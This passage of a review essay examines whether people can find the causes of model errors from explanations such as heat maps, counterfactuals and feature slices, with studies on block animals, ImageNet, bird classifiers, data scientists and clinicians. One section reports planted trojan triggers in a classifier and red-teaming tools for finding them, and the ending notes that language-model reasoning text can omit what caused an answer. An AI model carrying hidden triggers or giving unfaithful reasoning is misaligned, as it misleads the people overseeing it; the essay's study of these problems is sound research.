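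In another experiment in the same paper, online workers improved a text classifier meant to tell Christian writing from atheist writing. The classifier relied on words that happened to be common in its training data, such as authors' names. The workers saw the ten words that mattered most in each of ten documents and marked the ones to delete. After three rounds of deleting and retraining, the resulting classifiers did better on web pages from outside the training data. But the explanations already listed the features, so the workers only had to judge whether each word made sense. A highlighted patch of snow is harder to interpret because the viewer has to decide whether its colour, texture or position matters.

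### Two animals made of blocks

The husky classifier had only one cue, snow, which is large and familiar. Sixt and colleagues designed a harder test with a program called Two4Two, which draws two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs always sticks out, and the other slides along the spine, inwards for a Peeky and outwards for a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48, so a position between those two values fits either animal.

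The researchers then biased two more attributes, shape and colour. The blocks were mostly cubes when the legs clearly showed a Peeky and mostly round when they clearly showed a Stretchy. Near the middle of the scale the shape was random, so it gave the model no information beyond what the legs gave. In that ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, but with clear leg positions any colour was about equally likely. Colour was therefore useful to the model when the leg position was ambiguous, and the colour bias was hard to spot by eye. Background colour and posture had no connection with the class.

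Sixt and colleagues checked what the model had learned by changing one attribute at a time. The table adds results for the other attributes to those given earlier for shape and background. R² is the share of variance that the straight-line fit accounts for.

| Attribute | Predictions flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
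| Bending | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Sideways rotation | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Legs, colour and shape, which moved the score in a consistent direction, counted as relevant. Background and posture (bending and rotation) counted as irrelevant.

For the main study, they collected answers from 240 people with academic degrees, who had to watch three tutorial videos and pass comprehension tests. Each person saw one of three displays:

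- **Grid:** 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the model's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, with an "unsure" column in the middle. This was the control, since it shows only inputs and outputs.
- **Counterfactuals:** rows of pictures, each following one animal as it changes gradually and the model's score moves from one class to the other.
- **Concepts:** rows of example pictures with highlighted regions, one pair of rows for each concept that an algorithm had extracted from the network.

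The participants marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant "for the system" and wrote a sentence to justify each answer. Tossing a coin would score 50%. Marking everything as relevant would score 60%, because three of the five attributes were. The percentages of correct answers that Sixt and colleagues report are:

| Display | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
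|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

(The paper's text gives 31.7% for concepts overall.) The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not significant, so an elaborate explanation did about as well as a sorted page of examples. But the counterfactuals did much better on colour and worse on the background. Both differences were significant, though the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance.

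People who used the grid did little better than chance on colour, and their written answers show why. Many expected a relevant attribute to hold without exception. One person dismissed colour because there were "blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, but those who thought in terms of "more likely" coped better with the exceptions. With counterfactuals, the viewer sees a single animal's colour shift as the model's score changes, and so doesn't have to estimate a tendency across fifty different animals.

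People's mistakes about the background came from the same gradual changes. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to read the attributes off each picture and measured how much they changed along a row. The animal's colour changed by 0.440 on average and the background by only 0.045. In their written answers, 29 people reported no change in the background and rightly called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, of whom 12 concluded that the background was relevant and 9 thought the change too slight to matter. About 13 of the 62 people in this group got the background wrong, so these 12 account for nearly all the errors.

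Marking those 12 people wrong seems harsh, because they had noticed a real effect. Changing the background flipped 2.6% of predictions, and for those pictures the background was a feature-specific cause in the sense used so far. The experimenters needed a cut-off between relevant and irrelevant attributes, but the participants didn't know where it was. Asking participants to rank the attributes would have avoided this problem.

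People who had learned nothing from the concepts should have scored 50%, but 81% of this group wrongly called the background relevant and 68% wrongly called colour irrelevant, so something in the display must have misled them. Many had expected it to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One person complained that every image had "minimally the entire animal highlighted". Colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal cannot separate them, and Sixt and colleagues had predicted that concepts would do worse for this reason. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the model's score (0.21 to 0.34), so even an expert might have struggled to work out from them what the model used.

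### Who dropped out, and what synthetic animals leave out

During the main study, the researchers excluded and replaced 145 people who withdrew, skipped a video, ran out of time or failed a comprehension test twice. Two annotators then read the written answers of the 240 who finished and removed 48 people for copied text or serious misunderstandings. The grid group lost 9 people, the counterfactual group 18 and the concept group 21.

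This imbalance matters because the explanations may have caused some of the confusion, in which case removing confused people makes the explanations look better. If everyone the annotators removed had scored 50%, the grid and counterfactual groups would both have averaged about 77%. The counterfactual group would still have done better on colour, with 75% against 58% for the grid group. The finding that counterfactuals reveal the colour bias is therefore fairly robust, but their small overall lead is not.

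Nobody has prior beliefs about Peekies that could confound the results, but real users often have to contend with such beliefs. A doctor looking at a scan, for example, has strong expectations about what should matter. The participants also received a list of five attributes, whereas somebody investigating a real model has to think of an attribute such as colour before she can ask about it. Sixt and colleagues tested only one arrangement of biases, and they accept that others might be easier or harder to see. They argue that a method that fails on these drawings would probably also fail on photographs whose features overlap. That seems right, but a method that works on the drawings, as counterfactuals did for colour, might still fail on photographs.

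### Guessing what the classifier got wrong

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used real errors from a classifier that sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. Online workers saw a photograph and its correct label, and learned that the classifier had given a different label. They had to pick the classifier's label from five options. The other four were random ImageNet labels, so guessing would score 20%. Some workers also saw five heat maps of the photograph, made by three different methods.

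In a first run with 200 photographs, workers picked the right label 81% of the time without heat maps and 73% with them. However, the two conditions used different photographs, and most of the workers took part in both. Shen and Huang therefore repeated the experiment with 200 new photographs, showing the same photographs in both conditions but using different workers for each. Accuracy was again lower with heat maps, at 63% compared with 73% without them, which makes the first result much harder to dismiss.

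Workers with no explanation did well, probably because the classifier's wrong label often resembles the right one and a random label usually doesn't. In the second run, Shen and Huang judged that the classifier had confused similar-looking things in 112 of the 200 photographs. Workers could often solve these by choosing the option that looked most like the picture. The heat maps lowered accuracy on these photographs from 84% to 66%, enough to account for almost all of the overall loss. Perhaps the maps, one of which blacked out all but 20% of the picture, distracted people from the general resemblance.

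In eighteen photographs from the second run, the classifier seemed to have relied on context, which makes them more like the snow example. For instance, it labeled a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain. Workers' accuracy on these photographs fell from 59% without heat maps to 41% with them, even though heat maps should help most here, since they could highlight the bathroom. However, the group is small, and the researchers inferred the causes by looking at the images, without testing whether changing the context would change the label. Workers did slightly better with heat maps, but not significantly, when the classifier had labeled a second object in the photograph or seemed to have used only part of the right one.

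A worker can also guess which wrong label the classifier gave without knowing what caused the error. She could choose "shower curtain" because she realises that the classifier relied on the room, or just because it seems more plausible than the other four options (trombone, goose, tank and pizza).

### Snow, leaves and foxes

Heat maps helped in some of the experiments by Colin and colleagues, who recruited 1,150 online participants across three tasks. In each of three sessions, people studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures without heat maps. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives percentage accuracy in the last session, and asterisks mark methods with a statistically significant benefit on that task.

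| Heat map in training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4* | 58.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3* | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0* | 86.3* | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1* | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1* | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |

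The wolf and husky task was a new version of the snow experiment, with separate groups of people. It supports the original result, since people who trained with the better heat maps clearly learned more than people who trained without any. Recognising the animal gave no advantage on these balanced pictures, so people who reached 84% must have used the background, or something closely related to it, whether or not they could have named it.

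In the leaf task, the classifier separated two plant families that people could not tell apart by leaf shape. Participants had to discover that finer details, such as veins and leaf edges, mattered. Three methods helped, though the gains were smaller, partly because people who trained without explanations already reached 79%. The best method also depended on the task. Plain gradient maps gave no significant benefit for wolves and huskies, and Grad-CAM gave none for leaves. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly in both, so a method's success on one task gives little guidance for choosing a method for a new problem.

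The leaf and husky tasks were not about explaining errors. The leaf classifier used a legitimate strategy, and the husky classifier used the background for both correct and incorrect predictions. The fox task was about the errors of a standard ImageNet classifier, and it was the only task where no method helped significantly.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps failed here because they show only where to look, and the two foxes look alike in the regions that matter. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task, and found that explanations helped less when those regions looked more alike. A standard measure of faithfulness didn't predict which maps helped people. The similarity explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from six methods on only three tasks, and the fox task differs from the others in more than one way.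 Most importantly, nobody had planted a cause for the fox classifier's mistakes, so there may have been no single feature behind them that a person could name. In that case, even someone who read the heat maps perfectly would have failed.

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested concept-based explanations on similar tasks with 465 people, using wolves and huskies, otters and beavers, and the two kinds of fox. Its method finds the few internal features that are enough to reproduce a prediction, then blurs parts of the image until one of those features switches off, and shows the region responsible. People who trained with it predicted the classifier's outputs better than people who trained with ACE or *CRAFT* (2022), two earlier ways of extracting concepts. The gains were significant for the first two pairs of animals but not for the foxes.

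The group without explanations did best on the foxes. But that group scored 84% in its last session, compared with 59% in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, so the pictures were probably much easier to predict. Explanations didn't help people with this pair of animals in either experiment.

### Picking a planted trigger from a list

These experiments all gave people pictures that contained the relevant feature. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested tools for a user who has no such pictures. They planted "trojans" in an ImageNet classifier. A trojan is a defect that makes a particular trigger produce a particular wrong label. For example, the classifier learned to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas.

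Four of the twelve triggers were small patches pasted into the picture, such as a smiley face. Another four were natural objects, such as a fork or a doughnut, and the last four were styles that changed the look of the whole picture, such as the texture of jellybeans. On new pictures, the patches produced the intended wrong label 92% to 98% of the time and the styles 82% to 100%. The natural objects did so only 31% to 43% of the time, although they are perhaps the most realistic defects.

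The tools start from a suspicious label and search for image features that push the classifier towards it. Some generate new images, and one searches a large collection of natural images. If forks cause a model to label images "cicada", a tool that works will show an engineer investigating that label pictures that look like forks, even if her own data contains none.

Casper and colleagues gave each of nine tools to a different group of 100 people, and another 100 saw the output of all nine together. For each trigger, participants looked at ten pictures from the tool and chose which of eight options they resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No group using a single tool chose correctly more than half the time overall, and no single tool worked in general for style triggers. The group that saw all nine together did best, though not by a significant margin.

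A score of almost 50% on a question with eight options would still be useful to an engineer, but this test was easier than her job. It listed the possible answers, whereas she would have to describe an odd, computer-made picture in her own words. Forced choice can also produce correct answers by accident. One tool's pictures looked essentially random, and Casper and colleagues suspect that people sometimes chose the correct style because the noise happened to resemble it more than the alternatives. A control group that chose among the eight options without seeing any pictures would have shown whether some options were more popular. The researchers add that models tend to learn trojans very strongly, so ordinary defects may be harder to find.

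They also tested 16 attribution methods without human participants, by checking whether each heat map matched the position of a pasted trigger. Most struggled to beat a simple program that draws the edges in a picture. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently did better. It is one of the attribution methods closest to the flip test.

### The cause of one particular failure

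The loan officer asked why the model rejected the nurse in particular. Hardly any experiments ask people that kind of question. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It uses a software agent that makes coffee in a simple computer game. The recipes include ingredients such as lava, so participants can't rely on what they know about coffee.

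The researchers trained the agent in a world where nothing was moved, blocked or removed. They then tampered with one object and recorded the agent's failure. In one of the four scenarios, they removed an object that the recipe didn't need. The agent depended on it anyway, which is a good example of relying on a spurious feature.

Seventy lay people watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to act correctly. Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so random guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

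Singh and colleagues report that the generated pictures significantly improved people's understanding of the agent's behaviour. This fits the success of counterfactuals with the colour of the block animals, since the pictures are counterfactuals too. The pictures also leave participants much less to work out, because they can compare the actual world with the one the agent needed to succeed and look for the difference. This is a reasonable way to help users, but such pictures are much harder to produce when a model has many inputs and nobody knows in advance which to restore.

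Other recent experiments stop short of asking for the feature behind a given error:

- In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), people judged whether a prediction was correct. They rated wrong predictions lower when they saw similar cases chosen with the important features in mind (2.49 against 2.83 with ordinary similar cases), while their ratings of correct predictions hardly differed. They didn't have to say what had gone wrong.
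- The 100 online workers in *DEXTER* (2025) rated how well a written report reflected the presence or absence of bias in a classifier.
- For *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people picked the most accurate of three models that gave the same answers with different explanations. The researchers had selected pictures on which the more accurate models had the more reasonable-looking explanations, so choosing the most plausible explanation was enough.
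- With language models, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) had 16 people look for where and why a chain of reasoning went wrong.

One reason for the shortage is that planting a bias in a model doesn't establish what caused each error, just as the bank's reliance on postcodes didn't explain the nurse's rejection. An experimenter would have to run the flip test on every case that participants see. This would be easy with Two4Two, which can redraw a single misclassified animal with a different colour or background. Participants could then say which change would have corrected the label, and the experimenter could check their answers by running the model on the redrawn images.

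The table compares the experiments. Only the one by Singh and colleagues asks participants to name what caused one particular failure.

| Study | Task | Chance | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Say how a wolf and husky classifier decides | Not defined (free answer) | None; same 27 people before and after | 12 named snow or background before explanations, 25 after |
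| Sixt and colleagues | Mark five attributes as relevant or irrelevant | 50% | Grid of sorted predictions | Grid 80.8%, counterfactuals 84.5%, concepts 32.2% |
| Shen and Huang | Pick the wrong label that a classifier gave | 20% | Same task without heat maps | Without and with heat maps: 81% and 73%, then 73% and 63% |
| Colin and colleagues | Predict labels, wolves and huskies | 50% | Training without explanations | 62.9% without, 67.9% to 84.1% with |
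| Colin and colleagues | Predict labels, leaves | 50% | Training without explanations | 78.6% without, 79.5% to 86.3% with |
| Colin and colleagues | Predict labels, foxes | 50% | Training without explanations | 58.8% without, 54.1% to 62.6% with; no significant benefit |
| Geng and colleagues | Predict labels, three pairs of animals | 50% | Training without explanations; two earlier concept methods | Significantly better than the earlier methods on two pairs; on foxes, no explanation did best |
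| Casper and colleagues | Pick a planted trigger from eight options | 12.5% | None | No single tool above 50% |
| Singh and colleagues | Name the object and event behind one failure | 6.25% | Video and snapshots only | Significantly better understanding with counterfactual pictures |

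## Do developers and doctors do better than lay people?

Most of the people who tried to name a misleading feature in these experiments were online workers or graduates of any subject, but in practice developers and doctors often have to do this job. A developer knows how models tend to go wrong and can run tests on them, and a doctor knows what a scan ought to show, so either might find a cause that a lay person would miss. Some knowledge of machine learning is not enough by itself. About half of the 200 testers in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had trained a model before, and the typical tester still didn't reject the spurious model. Most studies of experts didn't give lay people the same task, so the comparison has to be indirect.

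### An intern's bird classifier

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine-learning practitioners debug an image classifier for an hour each. Six had built at most one computer-vision model, five had up to four years of experience with such models, and seven had more. In the scenario, an intern has left behind a classifier for ten bird species, and the company wants to know whether the model is usable and, if not, what to improve.

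The researchers created the faults by choosing the photographs. In training, every gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus and no other bird did. Some of the test photographs had no cactus, so this fault produced visible errors. Hooded mergansers appeared with water in both the training and test photographs, so the model could label them correctly for the wrong reason. The pine grosbeaks in the training photographs were red males, and the model confused the yellow females with another species.

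The practitioners had a tool with several kinds of explanation. It showed SmoothGrad heat maps and a table of which species the model confused. Online workers had named the regions that the heat maps highlighted, so the tool could also list features in words, such as "cactus", and show how often each appeared with a given label. Another page described what a bird expert would look for. A search page let users pick a feature and see how the model had labelled all the photographs that contained it.

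Participants earned one point for describing a fault and proposing a sensible correction, and half a point for the description alone. They found 3.5 faults on average, and some experienced participants found 7. Balayn and colleagues counted two thirds of the participants as successful. This is one of the better results in the literature, especially since participants had to describe the faults in their own words, without a list of options.

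However, the researchers gave participants some help by bringing up four specific failures after a period of free exploration. Participants seldom considered that a correct label might rest on the wrong feature until prompted. Those who found such a fault unaided often came across it while investigating an error, or were surprised to see "water" in the list of features. The study also had no group that worked without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the tool.

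Experience with computer vision generally helped. The beginners who found at most one fault didn't know where to start. But three of the seven most experienced people also found at most one, because they didn't want to look for faults in the model's features. Balayn and colleagues left these three out of their charts, so the charts overstate how much experience helped.

Most of the practitioners' mistakes were errors of reasoning. Some assumed that whatever the heat map highlighted in a correctly labelled photograph was a proper feature, and then dismissed the features highlighted in misclassified photographs as irrelevant. With the gila woodpecker, that reasoning could lead someone to accept the cactus as a proper feature and dismiss the wings as irrelevant. Others formed a hypothesis from very few images, didn't check it, and proposed a correction for a fault that wasn't there. One participant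 decided early on that the model relied too much on colour, looked at other species for confirmation, and never worked out which colours or species were the problem. The search page was the best place to test such ideas, but only half of the participants used it.

One failure resembled the question about the nurse's loan because it concerned a single case, a lesser goldfinch that the model had labelled a hairy woodpecker. Only two participants, both very experienced, proposed a plausible cause. The others said they had no similar errors to compare it with. Their objection seems fair, because the only good evidence from one photograph comes from changing part of it and seeing how the model responds, and the tool could not edit photographs.

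### Describing a group of errors

Software can collect similar errors for people to compare. A slice discovery algorithm finds groups of similar images, called slices, on which a model makes many errors. A person then describes what the images in each slice have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such descriptions are true.

The participants were 15 computer-science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had worked in the field. The model detected everyday objects in photographs, and nobody had planted its errors. Each student saw 12 slices of 20 images and, for each slice, wrote down a kind of photograph on which the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Some slices came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot. Others were random samples of the model's errors.

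To check a description, the researchers collected up to 40 photographs that matched it and computed

gap = (accuracy on all photographs of the object) − (accuracy on the matching photographs)

Johnson and colleagues used a sample of photographs to estimate each accuracy, and called a description correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of those (51%) were correct. The table gives their results for each kind of slice.

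| Slices from | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. Students found both algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted PlaneSpot's images as well as Domino's, so they could not tell from the images that their descriptions of PlaneSpot's slices were wrong more often. Across the two algorithms, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images.

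A description can easily fit the images in a slice and still be wrong, because of how the algorithms select images. Suppose a model misses 20% of giraffes, whether or not they are beside a fence. Of 200 photographs of giraffes beside fences, it misses 40, and an algorithm that looks for similar errors could put 20 of those in a slice. A student who sees the slice writes "giraffes beside a fence". Her description fits every image, but fences don't affect how often the model misses giraffes. She can't tell this from the slice, because it leaves out the 160 giraffes beside fences that the model detected.

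People also disagreed about how to describe the slices. Three students described each slice. Of the 40 slices that the algorithms produced, all three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter, and three different descriptions for 30%. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since a slice can contain more than one real weakness. But a company that asks one engineer to describe a slice may well act on a different hypothesis than another engineer would have given.

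Even a correct description only shows where a model fails. If the model often misses broccoli on pizza, the cause could be the pizza, the size of the pieces or the melted cheese over them. An engineer who wants to know which feature causes the failure still has to test each one.

An earlier study of professional engineers seems much more favourable. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow, a tool that looks for visual features whose presence or absence is associated with errors. In one example, a classifier gets 31% of purses wrong overall, but 42% of those that score low on a feature that seems to represent a buckle. Fourteen practitioners at Microsoft each used Barlow to inspect two image classes. They saw the error rate for each group of images, some examples, and pictures meant to illustrate the feature.

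All 14 participants could describe the features for at least one of their two classes, and 10 could for both. One thought that a feature looked like a "hair detector" and said the model shouldn't use it to recognise seat belts. The participants also suggested many repairs, most often collecting more data, and they liked the tool.

But Singla and colleagues report no check of whether these hypotheses were right, and Johnson and colleagues say that the study did not validate them. Barlow offers some protection against the mistake with the giraffes, because it calculates the error rate over all the images in a class where a feature is weak or strong, including those the model got right. That doesn't establish that the feature responds to hair, or that covering the hair would change the label, and the paper describes the analysis as correlational. The first class each participant saw was also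 one whose features online workers had found easy to describe. The study is good evidence that engineers can turn such displays into plausible hypotheses and plans, but only about half of the plausible hypotheses in the later study survived a check.

### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

Developers might do better with tables of data, where the features already have names. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 in the United States in 1994. Five used SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The other six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can plot and inspect each one.

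Kaur and colleagues had tampered with the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. This made the predictions jump at 38. The table shows how many people noticed each of the four faults.

| Fault | Noticed by, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age set to 38 for some high earners | 4 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 |
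| Education included as two features | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |

That makes 11 detections out of a possible 44. The paper reports a higher figure, an average of 2.5 issues out of six, because it includes two easier questions. One was whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and 10 of the 11 participants saw the problem. The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted, and each question directed people to the relevant feature. Despite missing most of the issues, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

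The spike at age 38 was visible, but some data scientists explained it away. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test used the same altered ages that the model had learned from, so it was bound to agree. In this case the explanation was faithful and pointed to the right feature, but these data scientists missed the fault in the age data. They could have found it by asking why so many high earners were exactly 38.

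Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the real charts, so they hadn't ignored the charts completely. But they rated the model no less ready for deployment and were no more likely to express suspicion about the model or the tool. About two thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness above neutral. More experienced data scientists were less prone to this.

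The survey probably understates what a careful data scientist could do, because participants couldn't explore the data themselves. Kaur and colleagues also had no comparison group without explanation tools, so they can't tell whether the tools made participants more credulous or whether participants would have approved the model anyway.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Unlike the data scientists, doctors often have their own idea of the right answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this protects them from a biased model. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to the medical news outlet MDedge, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Participants read nine vignettes (short descriptions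 of hospital patients) and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over their unaided baseline when they saw predictions and explanations from an ordinary model. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4% gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it doesn't show what the explanations added. The drop is more worrying, because these clinicians knew enough to do better on their own and followed the model anyway.

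The explanations in this study were based on images, and a heat map is unlikely to reveal some biases. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia too readily in old patients. It can infer a patient's age from a chest X-ray, and some signs of age are in the lungs, where a doctor would also look for pneumonia. A heat map that highlights the lungs will therefore look as she expects. A bias involving body weight would be hard to detect for much the same reason, since weight affects the appearance of the whole chest. The block animals raised the same difficulty because their colour and shape occupied the same pixels. A model's reliance on a hospital tag is easier to detect because the tag occupies a separate part of the image.

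A bias of this kind is also hard to see in one patient at a time, because pneumonia in an 85-year-old is not unusual. To notice the bias, a doctor would have to compare the model's diagnoses for old and young patients with similar lungs, or for the same scan with and without the signs of age. A doctor can't make either comparison from a handful of vignettes, however much medicine she knows.

### Radiologists and step-by-step advice

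Written explanations can convey more than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. Some radiologists had no AI help, and the others had advice from GPT-4, which newer models had long overtaken by the time the paper appeared. The advice was either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

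The table shows the main results from Spitzer and colleagues. Where it gives a range for wrong advice, the lower figure is for cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was correct, and the higher figure is for cases where both were wrong. For the list, only the first diagnosis counts as GPT-4's advice.

| Format | GPT-4 correct, of 20 cases | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed wrong advice |
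|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 13 | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 16 | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those shown a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list, which seems to have discouraged radiologists from thinking of other diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis.

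The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the single diagnosis must therefore have come mostly from the cases where GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 was right about one more case when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists accepted its correct advice more often (91% to 94%, against 81% to 90%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's advice was equally good in all three formats, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They point out that this comparison excludes cases where the advice could have made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

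So the reasoning may well have helped, but perhaps by persuading radiologists to accept good advice rather than by helping them detect bad advice. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so they would have gained from agreeing with it more often, even without examining its reasons. Carton and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of toxic comments by choosing mostly comments that the model got wrong. In the radiology study, the step-by-step advice was wrong in only four cases, too few to show much about how well radiologists detect errors.

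### Fifty-one studies of clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. More than two thirds used feature attributions, mostly heat maps. The table gives the review's counts of results from studies that explicitly measured each outcome. "Safety" means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept a wrong prediction uncritically.

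| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians mostly like explanations and trust models more when they have them. But only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, and their results are much less favourable. In one, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had chosen to be wrong. In another, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. The two positive results came from systems designed to stop clinicians from accepting predictions too easily. One added friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations.

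The row on diagnostic decisions is probably too favourable to explanations. For example, Ud Din and colleagues count a study of 35 neurosurgeons as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. Predictions alone raised it to 87.7%, and the further gain from the heat maps was not significant. In the one study that tested a system during real emergency-department work, 45 physicians received accurate predictions with heat maps and didn't change their diagnoses.

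The quality of these studies is also low. Thirty-three of the 51 had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated the risk of bias as low in only eight, moderate in 13 and high in 31. (These add up to 52, so one study must have been counted twice.) The largest study in the review, with 118 participants, tested people who weren't medical experts.

### Where expertise helps

Expertise gives people better initial hypotheses. The only two practitioners who plausibly explained why the goldfinch was misclassified were very experienced. Someone who has seen other models fail will think of backgrounds and image processing as possible causes before a beginner does. Knowledge of the task is just as useful. Several people in the bird study said they struggled to interpret the lists of features because they didn't know much about birds.

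Doctors have a different advantage when they know the right answer. This knowledge helps them notice a wrong output but not find out what caused it, and Jabbour's study suggests that people don't always act on what they know.

The main advantage developers have over doctors is that they can run tests on the model. At the bank, an engineer can change how long the nurse has been in her job and run the model again, but might never suspect that the rejection was a mistake. The loan officer knows she would have repaid the loan but can't run that test. Most of these studies gave people either knowledge of the subject or the ability to run tests, but not both. The clinicians could not change a patient's apparent age and get a new diagnosis from the model, and the practitioners with the bird classifier had to learn about the species from a reference page.

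But people who can test a hypothesis don't always see a need to. Half of the practitioners ignored the search page, and some data scientists accepted the spike at age 38 because the chart was clear. This may be fairly easy to improve. When Balayn and colleagues warned participants that a model could use a bad feature and still produce a correct label, the participants reconsidered their conclusions. Those who were stuck began to find faults once they heard how others had used the explanations.

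## Can people find causes in the written reasoning and logs of language models?

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that writes out its reasoning before it decides. For the nurse it writes: "She started this job last month. Her income may not be stable yet. I would decline." This text seems to give the cause in plain English, so the loan officer no longer has to interpret a heat map or a table of scores. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that language models offer no guarantee that their answers are correct, so users have to use the reasoning text to help them decide whether to trust an answer.

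The text explains the rejection only if the decision depended on what the text says and the text mentions everything else the decision depended on. The model might have declined the nurse whatever it had written about her job, or her postcode might have helped cause the rejection without appearing in the text. Researchers can look for such omissions by changing the input. Amii's *Unreliable narrators*, an article from a Canadian AI institute, describes how Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of questions that were identical except that one contained a hint. If adding the hint changes the answer, the hint is a cause of the answer by the flip test, and reasoning text that doesn't mention it omits a cause. Such experiments have shown that reasoning text is not always faithful.

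Even a faithful text is of little use to the loan officer if she misjudges which of its sentences mattered.

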